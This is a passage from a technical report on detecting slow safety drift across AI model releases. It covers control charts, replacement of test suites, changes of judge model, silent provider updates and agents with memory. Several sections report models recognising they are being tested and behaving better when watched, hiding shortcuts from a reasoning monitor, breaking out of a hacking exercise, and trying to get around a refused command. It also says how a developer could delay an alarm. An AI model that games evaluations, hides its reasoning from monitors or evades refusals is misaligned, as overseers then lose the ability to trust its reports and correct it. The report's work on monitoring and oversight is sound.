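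A developer who tunes against the chart can delay its signal considerably, even without meaning to. Suppose a team tests five equally good candidates for each release and ships the one with the lowest failure score. That score will be about 1.2 standard errors too low because the team picked the luckiest of five. In the ten-release example, the CUSUM would then signal at about the seventh release. Scoring the chosen candidate again on unseen questions, and charting only the second score, removes this advantage. Someone who wanted to deceive the reviewer could also keep each shift below the allowance. This gains little against a fixed baseline, because a lasting rise of half a standard error is only 0.16 points, but the steps can add up if the baseline moves.

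Finally, a chart with one point per release doesn't show changes between releases. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measured effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. This is one case with few runs, but no trend across releases would have predicted the change.

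Cheap, frequent checks can cover these gaps. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and test whether the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens have shifted. Their method can detect one step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also describes a check that an ordinary customer can run, by recording a model's behaviour once and later testing whether it is still the same model. Neither check measures whether the new behaviour is worse, but both can show when to run the full evaluation suite again.

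### When an alarm sounds

An alarm means that a trait has probably moved, but not necessarily too far. In the example, the CUSUM signals at a failure rate of 3.0%, when the model has lost one point and may still be well within its total allowance. The reviewer then has time to investigate before the limit forces a decision, as long as the next release waits for the investigation to finish.

The first step is to run the current version and the fixed baseline again, on new questions and in the same session. The rerun needs to be larger than the routine test. With 2,000 questions each, the expected gap between 3.0% and 2.0% is only two standard errors, so the rerun would miss a real rise about half the time, and a team eager to ship would treat the missed rise as clearance. With 8,000 questions each, the gap is four standard errors.

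If the gap disappears, the judge model may have changed instead of the product. Li has the current judge score a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. The product cannot affect those answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, this check correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The check needs enough labelled answers and must be run often. With 50 answers and one check per 20 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs of another simulated change to the judge.

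The chart also helps to date the change. The last time the CUSUM stood at zero is a rough estimate of when the rise began, and rerunning the stored versions since then will show whether it was gradual or came with one release. A standard formula estimates the new level from the CUSUM at the alarm and the number of releases *N* since it last stood at zero:

μ + σ(k + C/N) = 2.0 + 0.31 × (0.5 + 7.08/5) = 2.6%

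The true rate is already 3.0%. The formula assumes a single jump, so it gives the average of the five releases, which understates the current rate when the rate has been rising. The fresh measurement is a better guide to how serious the problem is.

Xie lists the responses as recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, and suspending a feature. If the fallback is an older version, it has to predate the decline, since the previous release in the example still fails on 2.8%. After a repair, the reviewer should restart the chart with a head start and the old baseline. At the example's rates, that chart would detect a repeat of the trend at the fourth release instead of the fifth. Restarting from the current level would also stop the alarm, but that is a re-basing and needs the full procedure.

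## Keeping tests comparable when the tests themselves change

A fixed baseline is useful only while its scores can be compared with today's. Suppose the baseline refused 95% of the dangerous requests in a company's evaluation suite, and the version now in use refuses 91%. The company then writes a harder suite, on which the version in use scores 74% and the next candidate 73%. The reviewer sees a loss of 1 point, which is within a 2-point margin. But the comparison no longer includes the 4 points lost earlier, and nobody knows how far the candidate is from the baseline, because the baseline was never tested on the new suite. In effect, the company has re-based without naming a change, giving reasons or asking for approval.

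### Why developers replace their tests

Some tests become too easy. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. The company had written a harder set and planned to stop publishing results on the old one. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was reporting results on the harder set, modelled on difficult conversations with real users.

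Test questions also leak into training data, and a good score may then reflect memorization. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of AI essay scoring, checked for this by giving models the first 150 words of published essays and comparing what they wrote next with the real text. It found no sign of memorized essays, though it describes the check as weak. A developer who finds a leak has to write new questions.

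Old test suites also miss new abilities. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes several tests he had not seen before, including one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone. Sometimes a model has an ability before a test for it exists. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the test had not been created.

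New tests can favour new models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks from attacks designed to break its earlier models. It warns that those models therefore score lower. If two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks and their weaknesses are unrelated, a suite of attacks that broke the older model will break it nearly every time and the newer one about 10% of the time, although they are equally robust. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training. This tests whether the new robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias in the comparison. Adding an equal number of attacks found against the new model would reduce the bias.

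### The comparison lost with a retired test

The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, also drops two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI now uses automated attacks that it introduced with GPT-5.6. On attacks hidden in outside content, the defence succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. But readers can no longer compare Astra with older models on the two retired tests. OpenAI advises against comparing its new scores with those in earlier cards because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

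A saturated test is of little use for measuring progress, but it can still detect losses. A model that resists 998 of 1,000 attacks has almost no room to improve, but if it later resists only 980, its failures have increased tenfold, and any reviewer will notice. Keeping the test takes little more than computing time. OpenAI similarly tests new models on jailbreaks found in earlier periods. Reviewers will soon have to decide whether to keep the replacement tests too, because Astra already scores 99.99% on attacks in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

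OpenAI also reruns the older models in its tables on current tests. This is good practice, but the results may come from later versions with the same name rather than the versions it launched. An outsider who wants a fixed baseline needs to know which version produced each figure.

A small change in scoring can matter as much as a new test suite. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, tends to reward long replies, so OpenAI adjusts the score for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and credits shorter replies at the same rate. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score fell 2.8 points, from 58.4 to 55.6, but the adjusted score rose 0.5 points, from 56.5 to 57.0. OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can see that the direction of the change depends on the scoring rule.

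Wording had a larger effect in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise or otherwise broke its bounds in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer who clarified the instructions between two releases, for good reasons, could report that the rate of violations fell from 12% to 0.4% even if the model had not changed.

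### When a new judge model does the scoring

The audit of essay scoring shows how much updating a judge model can change the results. It appeared in August 2026 and was preregistered, meaning its author fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve judge models marked 2,377 student essays. The comparison of versions used 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. Each judge marked every essay three times.

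The audit measured severity, which is how far a judge's marks fall below the human marks on average. It also measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the table, a positive shift means the newer judge was more lenient.

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark | 90% interval for the change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
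| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance could explain. The author had predicted that agreement would stay within 0.02 each time, so a developer who monitored only agreement would notice nothing. The prediction was wrong, as none of the five comparisons showed equivalent agreement, and in four of them agreement measurably changed, improving in two and worsening in two.

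This is partly good news, because a developer who monitors agreement has some chance of noticing a new judge. Plain correlation would be much less useful, because adding 50 points to every mark leaves it unchanged. All 12 judges' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average marks differed by up to 219 points. A developer also can't extrapolate from the last update, because Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter.

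A change of judge can hide a change in the model's safety. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 4% to 5%. The old judge recognizes 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while the new judge recognizes 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If each version keeps the score from the judge in use when it was tested, the measured rate falls from 4.6% to 4.0%, and the model appears safer although it has become less safe. If the new judge also rescores the old version's answers, the measured rate rises from 3.3% to 4.0%, which understates the increase but correctly shows that the model got worse.

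Subtracting the average shift doesn't fully restore the old scores. When the audit calibrated each judge against 100 essays marked by people, the typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error matters most when a test requires a minimum score. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The audit covers only essays and a single hosting platform, so the errors may differ in size for safety judgements, which often involve choosing between two or three categories.

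### The same questions with a different meaning

Even if a test suite's wording stays the same, it can stop measuring the same thing when newer models are more likely to recognize it as a test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. In September 2026 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

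OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main findings, including that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores suggest that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

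A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *m*. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, then:

measured rate = (1 − a) × m

If the true rate *m* is 5%, Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 gives a measured rate of 3.6%. If a newer model also measures 3.6% but recognizes tests as often as Astra, its true rate is 6.1%, which is more than a fifth higher. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test. But a model may also recognize tests without writing that it has, which would make the undetected increase larger.

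OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained its own results. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, or 53% less. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but the check cannot rule out an effect from awareness that their reasoning did not mention.

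Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In the AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were, its attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Reviewers therefore can't assume which way to correct a score. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a test's scenario. It found more of this reasoning in alignment tests, capability tests and games, and warns that it may not stay visible in what the model writes.

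*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on its latest model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

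If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. A reviewer would have reported a large improvement by counting telltale words, a small improvement by counting admitted shortcuts, and a decline by inspecting the solutions.

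OpenAI's comparison of the two models on coding tasks is open to the same doubt. Its monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misconduct was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. Astra also did better on tests that score actions. For example, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

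To keep such scores comparable, a reviewer can run the monitor on known misconduct by each version and record how much it catches from the reasoning alone and from the actions alone. If it catches less only from the reasoning, scores that depend on the reasoning are no longer comparable with older ones. A developer can also track how realistic its tests are. OpenAI showed a judge pairs of coding sessions, one real and one simulated with Astra, and the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. If the judge could not tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

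### Ways to connect old and new tests

The most direct remedy is to rerun the stored baseline on the new suite. If the baseline in the opening example scored 82%, the candidate's 73% would be a loss of 9 points, and the reviewer would stop the release. This requires storage and extra runs, but the main difficulty is that old versions may be unable to attempt new tasks. A model that cannot operate a web browser will never make an unauthorized purchase, so its perfect score doesn't measure its caution.

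An overlap release is a version tested on both the old and the new suite. Astra became one in September 2026, when OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after publishing the Astra card and added Astra's results on the new editions in an appendix. Later models can be compared with Astra on the new tests, and Astra can still be compared with Sol on the old ones. Running both suites roughly doubles the testing work for that release. It also measures how much harder the new suite is using only one model, and the difference may not be the same for a much safer or less safe model.

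Anchor items keep part of the suite constant for longer. The developer sets aside questions that represent every kind of harm in the suite, never publishes them, excludes them from training, and includes them in each edition. Outsiders have to trust questions they cannot read, unless an independent evaluator holds them. A small set is also imprecise. If the baseline passes 98% of 400 anchor items and a new version passes 97%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points (treating all answers as independent), so reviewers could not distinguish a real 1-point loss from chance. Anchor items also become less informative as models learn to recognize that kind of test, so the developer should replace a few at a time and run each new item alongside the one it will replace.

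Freezing the judge removes one source of change, but only a developer who holds the judge's weights can do it. During the essay audit, the hosting platform withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before it could mark the English essays. A frozen judge also becomes less reliable over time, because it may miss faults in the more sophisticated answers of later models, and a team that trains against its verdicts will learn which faults it misses. It is better to keep the frozen judge and have the new one score the same answers alongside it for at least one release. Running both need not be expensive, as the audit's 110,571 model calls cost about $460.

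Samples scored by people are the only reference here that does not depend on another model. Rescoring the same 20 essays would have detected four of the audit's five judge changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays. To test for rare harmful answers, the sample has to contain many more of them than ordinary traffic does. People are slower and more expensive than models, and they disagree about individual cases, but their average severity can still be very consistent. On the English essays, the two trained human markers differed by about 1% of the scale, and the AI judges by 15 to 33%.

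### Linking scores and the error that builds up

If an old version is gone, a reviewer can estimate what a new score would have been on the old test. Examination boards do this routinely, since they cannot bring back earlier students to sit this year's paper. In linear linking, two scores are equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from their means. Suppose 400 students sit both papers. The old paper has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new one a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 8. Then:

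old-paper score = 60 + (10/8) × (new-paper score − 52)

A student who scores 60 on the new paper is one standard deviation above the mean, which corresponds to 70 on the old paper. Adding only the 8-point difference between the means would give 68.

The link has an error of its own because it depends on which students took part. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two papers, *N* the number of students and *z* the number of standard deviations from the mean, the standard error is approximately:

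10 × √[(1 − ρ) × (2 + (1 + ρ)z²) / N]

With a correlation of 0.8, the error at *z* = 1 is 0.44 points. AI developers have to link tests using model versions instead of students, and a company may have only five that were run on both suites. By the same formula, the error would be about nine times as large, and the formula underestimates the error for so small a sample. If the old version still runs, rerunning it is much better than linking.

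Errors accumulate when a reviewer links each test or judge to the one before it. If the errors are independent, the total error after *k* links is √*k* times the error of one link. In the essay audit, changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points in a single case. The table compares a chain of links that each have this typical error with calibrating every new judge directly against the human scores.

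| Judge changes since the baseline | Typical error when linked to the previous judge | Typical error when linked directly to human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 26.4 | 6.6 |

After nine changes, the error of the chain is larger than the smallest real shift in the audit. Errors in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If leaked anchor items make each new version look half a point better than it is, the errors total 4.5 points over nine links, whereas nine random errors of 0.44 come to only 1.3. Keeping the anchor items secret therefore reduces the error of a long chain more than adding more items does.

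The reviewer should count the linking error against the total allowance. Suppose the allowance is 5 points and the estimated loss since the baseline is 3.5. With one link, the loss could plausibly be as high as 4.2 points, so the release passes. With nine links, it could reach 5.7, and the reviewer can no longer show that the loss is within the allowance, even before adding the test's ordinary noise.

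## Finding accumulated change in systems already deployed

A company that has stored its old versions can rerun them on today's tests. Outsiders, including businesses that have built products on another company's model, usually can't, so they have to work from published scores and answers saved at the time. Researchers have compared released models in this way since 2023 and have found many large changes. Most took only two measurements, though, which can't show whether a system is drifting steadily, changed once, or moves up and down.

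### Studies that compare two dates

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. According to Chishti and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, but both models had begun to make more formatting mistakes, so the drop is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 could program. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. According to Kaplan, the researchers also asked the same version the same questions twice, and reported that its answers differed at rates of 2.8%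 and 7.0%.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is a more recent comparison of models that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to get harmful answers, half of them with an image. The researchers gave the prompts to four models and later to the models' successors, and people rated every answer for harm. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

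| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Ford and colleagues write the overall changes as +8%, +10%, −7% and −5%, but these are percentage points. Claude's 10-point rise doubled the rate at which attacks succeeded, whereas Pixtral's 7-point fall reduced it by about a ninth. GPT's overall figure combines a threefold increase in attack success on prompts with images and a slight decrease on text prompts.

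The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The table uses the rates in the study's appendix, but the main text gives different rates for the older models. With the main text's figures, GPT's increase would be about 21 points and Qwen's improvement would disappear. Also, a panel of 17 people rated the older models and a different panel of 12 rated the newer ones. In the study's statistical model, the standard error for the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o is four times that for GPT-4o with Pixtral 12B, which the same panel rated. If the second panel had also rated a sample of the older answers, Ford and colleagues could have separated a change in the models from a change in the raters.

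The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Their developers may have intended that, in which case some of the additional harm is a side effect. Attacks on GPT and Claude succeeded more often under either set of figures, but one update per family isn't enough to establish a trend.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared two tests of a model whose name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", had stayed the same. OpenAI offered it so that outsiders could test the model that ChatGPT was using. In each test, another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, starting from the same 14 prompts. A GPT-5 judge scored harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

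In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By early October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The change was a large improvement, but anyone still relying on the August result in October would have believed that harmful behaviour was far more common than helpful behaviour.

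### Studies that looked more than twice

*ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed ChatGPT from month to month. The model's reading comprehension score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. The model then seemed stable until another marked change between June and July. On a test of recognizing emotions, it scored 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. A researcher who tested only in June and September would have found almost no change and missed the 4-point rise in July.

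A model's moral preferences can change just as suddenly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) had models choose whom a driverless car should save. The preview and first full version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both strongly favoured passengers (−0.7, on a scale where 0 means no preference). The next version strongly favoured pedestrians (+0.7). People in the same kind of experiment only slightly favoured pedestrians (+0.1).

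*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test for a steady trend because it covers three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, with three versions of the instructions. Scores differed by an average of 8.0 points between one generation and the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Scores fell in 47.5% of these comparisons.

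The published scores cover three generations of four model families on five tests, which gives 20 sequences of three scores. Five sequences rose twice, four fell twice, and 11 changed direction. If each step had been a coin toss, the expected numbers would be five, five and ten. So these models changed a great deal from one generation to the next, but their scores kept moving in the same direction no more often than chance would predict.

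One of the four declines does look like accumulated loss. Gemma's score for truthfulness fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then to 29.7%. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it would have seen losses of 9.6 and 5.5 points, and might have concluded from the smaller second loss that the problem was fading, although the total loss had reached 15.1 points. Qwen's scores on a test of social bias show how much the choice of reference version can matter. They were 40.7%, 65.0% and 43.0%, so the third generation was 22 points worse than the second but slightly better than the first.

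The study has weaknesses. None of the models has more than 12 billion weights, some generations differ in size, and four of the five tests are modified versions of the originals. Fan and colleagues also kept only the number of correct answers for each model, so nobody can check which answers changed from right to wrong.

The last two public studies examine moral values. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles. Kaplan also cites work by M. Z. Naser that traced moral values across released editions of 14 models. Naser covered enough editions to reveal a trend, but Kaplan points out that neither Naser nor the other researchers he surveys state the smallest change they could have detected.

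| Study | What it compared | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | Two dates | Large differences in both directions |
| Ford and colleagues | Two generations | A difference of uncertain size |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two dates, one model name | A reversal |
| Tu and colleagues | Successive months | Sudden steps with stable periods between them |
| Fan and colleagues | Three generations | Frequent reversals and a few steady series |
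| Naser, as cited by Kaplan | Editions of 14 models | Changes, but steady drift and noise are hard to separate |
| Chishti and colleagues | Seven models, some on two days | Cannot separate a silent update from chance |

The record is therefore much better evidence that old scores go out of date than that deployed models decline slowly, but it doesn't rule out slow decline. A loss of half a point per release would be too small to detect in any of these studies, and few of them include enough observations to show the cumulative loss.

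### Changes that nobody announced

The last study in the table shows how hard it is to confirm from outside that a model was silently updated. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. Claude Sonnet 4's database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a hint that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it. Sonnet 4.5 stayed stable over the same two days.

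But they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. Suppose each of the 25 prompts passes 95% of the time at random, and a tester runs each once a day. The chance that at least one of them passes on the first day and fails on the second is:

1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.05)²⁵ = 0.70

One such failure is therefore not evidence of an update. If the function had first passed 19 of 20 runs and later failed 15 of 20, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

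Some silent changes affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, Anthropic reported three faults that had degraded its models without any change to the interface. One misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4's requests. If those requests had scored 10 points lower than the rest, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points, within a 2-point margin. An auditor should spread the questions over several days and times of day, and look for clusters of unusually bad answers as well as a lower average.

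Test results can also depend on whether the auditor uses a model's website or its API. Kirgis and colleagues ran their October conversations both on the ChatGPT website and through the API. Harmful behaviour by GPT-4o was almost twice as common through the API, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI describes the two versions as closely matched. An auditor who compared an old API score with a new one from the website could mistake this difference for the effect of an update.

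A useful archive records the exact model name, how it was accessed, the date, the settings, the full prompts and every answer. The answers matter most, because a new judge can rescore them years later, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. It also helps to test a second model from the same provider each time, as Kirgis and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If both models' results shift together, the auditor should suspect a change in the test before a change in the models. Frequent single-token checks can help show when a change happened.

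An operator has more evidence to work with, because it controls much of what determines a system's behaviour. *Recursive Governance* recommends keeping every approved system prompt in a register with its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character is altered. The software checks the prompt against this code at every run and suspends the agent if they don't match. The framework also calls for a log of each run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results that nobody can edit afterwards. These records let an investigator rule out the operator's own changes before blaming the provider.

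### Agents that change between releases

An AI agent may keep notes about its users and past tasks and use them in later tasks. Some systems also keep training while in use. Either kind of system can change every day without a new release, so there is no natural time to review it. Two copies of the same product may also come to behave differently because they have had different users.

The available experiments mostly measure change that accumulates over one long interaction. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. Testers who stopped after four turns would have wrongly rated GPT-4o as the better model. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) examines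 how prolonged exposure to stories of bullying, betrayal and loneliness can degrade a model's moral reasoning, even when nobody is trying to break its safeguards.

Helm and colleagues' simulation of agents that learned from one another comes closer to continued learning, but none of this work measures an assistant that has kept memories across conversations for months. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that no conversation could influence another, and they suspect that memory makes reinforcement of delusions worse.

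An outsider could test this by running several weeks of scripted conversations on one account and leaving a second account unused. Asking both the same questions on the same day would show the effect of the accumulated history, even if the provider had changed the model in the meantime.

### Snapshots and fixed probes

The operator can do better by saving snapshots of the agent. Each snapshot has to contain everything that affects the agent's behaviour: the model's identifier (or its weights, if the operator holds them), the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the documents the agent can consult, and its memory. The operator can then combine parts from different dates to find what caused a change in behaviour. The figures in this invented example are the share of test tasks in which an agent spends money without the required approval.

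| | Memory at approval | Memory now |
|---|---|---|
| Model at approval | 2% | 5% |
| Model now | 3% | 9% |

The rate has risen by 7 points. The new memory alone adds 3 points and the new model alone adds 1. The other 3 appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the newer model follows its notes more literally. A reviewer who tested the new model with the original memory would have seen a rise from 2% to 3% and approved the model. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the top row can no longer be measured, but the bottom row still shows how much the memory contributes.

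Fixed probes are questions or small tasks that the operator repeats for as long as the agent is deployed. They serve the same purpose as anchor items in an evaluation suite, but an agent with memory may remember them, and fifty questions about unauthorized spending could themselves change how it handles money. The operator should therefore copy the live agent, run the probes on the copy with its tools disconnected from real accounts, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator can then plot the results on a control chart, using the originally approved agent's results as the baseline.

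### Deciding when to review and what to restore

A review can start after a fixed time or after a fixed amount of change, and each rule misses cases that the other catches. If an agent normally saves 40 notes a day and the operator reviews it after every 1,000, a review happens every 25 days. If the agent gets busier and saves 200 notes a day, the review happens after five days, whereas a monthly schedule would have let 6,000 notes accumulate. But if nobody uses the agent, it saves no notes, so the count won't trigger a review even if the provider replaces the underlying model. The operator needs both rules, with a review as soon as either applies.

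Counting notes is a crude measure of change, because a single note that "the customer has approved all purchases in advance" can matter more than a thousand notes recording delivery addresses. A shift in the probe results or any note that grants a permission should therefore also start a review. Each review has to compare the agent with its state at first approval, not only with its state at the previous review.

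When a review finds too much change, the operator can go back to an earlier snapshot. It can find the last good one among 64 daily snapshots by testing the middle one, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating. Six tests are enough if the fault persisted once it appeared and each test is large enough to be reliable. If the fault came and went, the search can end on the wrong day, so the operator should also test a few snapshots on either side of the one it finds.

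Restoring an agent is harder than restoring a model, because the agent's old memory lacks every order, complaint and change of address since the snapshot. The operator can copy the facts back in and leave out notes about how to behave, but some notes contain both. Restoration also doesn't cancel payments or recall messages that the agent has already sent. If the old model is gone, the operator has to combine the old memory with a new model, and that untested combination needs its own review before the agent goes back into service.

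### Suspending an agent when its model changes

*Recursive Governance*, published in July 2026 and written with banks in mind, proposes to make such a review compulsory whenever a provider changes the model. During validation, the framework converts the agent's written reasoning on each task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the highest-risk agents it averages at least 500 of these, and people have to judge at least a tenth of the underlying reasoning acceptable. The average becomes the reference. In use, the framework averages the latest 100 runs and calculates the distance from the reference:

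D = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two averages, so *D* is 0 when they point in the same direction. When *D* passes a threshold, a person examines recent runs. If *D* exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or the first warning stays unresolved for too long, the system suspends the agent and every other agent that relies on its output. This reference stays fixed until the model changes, so it can reveal slow drift from memory or changing use.

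When the provider releases a new model, the system suspends the agent, deletes the reference, and builds a new one during revalidation. This treats the provider's update as a change the operator must approve, with no exceptions for the riskiest agents. Deleting the old reference is reasonable because a new model may express equally sound reasoning in different words.

But the comparison then starts over, and only the validation tests limit how far the behaviour can have moved. Comparing each new reference with the one before would not be enough. Suppose every new model turned the average by 8 degrees in the same direction. *D* would be 0.010 each time, about half the 0.020 threshold in the framework's simulation. After five models, the angle from the first reference would be 40 degrees and *D* would be 0.234, almost 12 times the threshold. For small angles, *D* grows with the square of the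 angle, so five equal steps produce nearly 25 times the distance of one.

A better repair is to compare actions instead of wording. The operator can keep a set of tasks and a record of how the originally approved agent handled each one, including which tools it used, what it spent and when it asked for permission. Every new model then performs the same tasks with the agent's current memory loaded, and its total difference from the original records must stay within a set limit. If the company wants the agent to act differently, it can replace that part of the record and explain why.

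The trigger can also miss a model update, because the framework detects new models by regularly checking the version through the provider's API. If the provider updates a model without changing its identifier, the framework will notice only if the agent's reasoning shifts enough to raise an alarm. It is unknown how small a shift the framework would catch in practice, because the only test was a simulation of 17 agents with artificial vectors, in which the agents that had drifted were 3.3 to 8.3 times over their thresholds.

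Suspension is also disruptive if the provider releases a new model every few weeks, and an operator under pressure might classify an agent as low-risk to avoid suspending it. If the provider still offers the old model, the operator can leave the agent running on it while a copy goes through validation on the new one.

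## Handling anomalies and exceptions so that they do not become precedents

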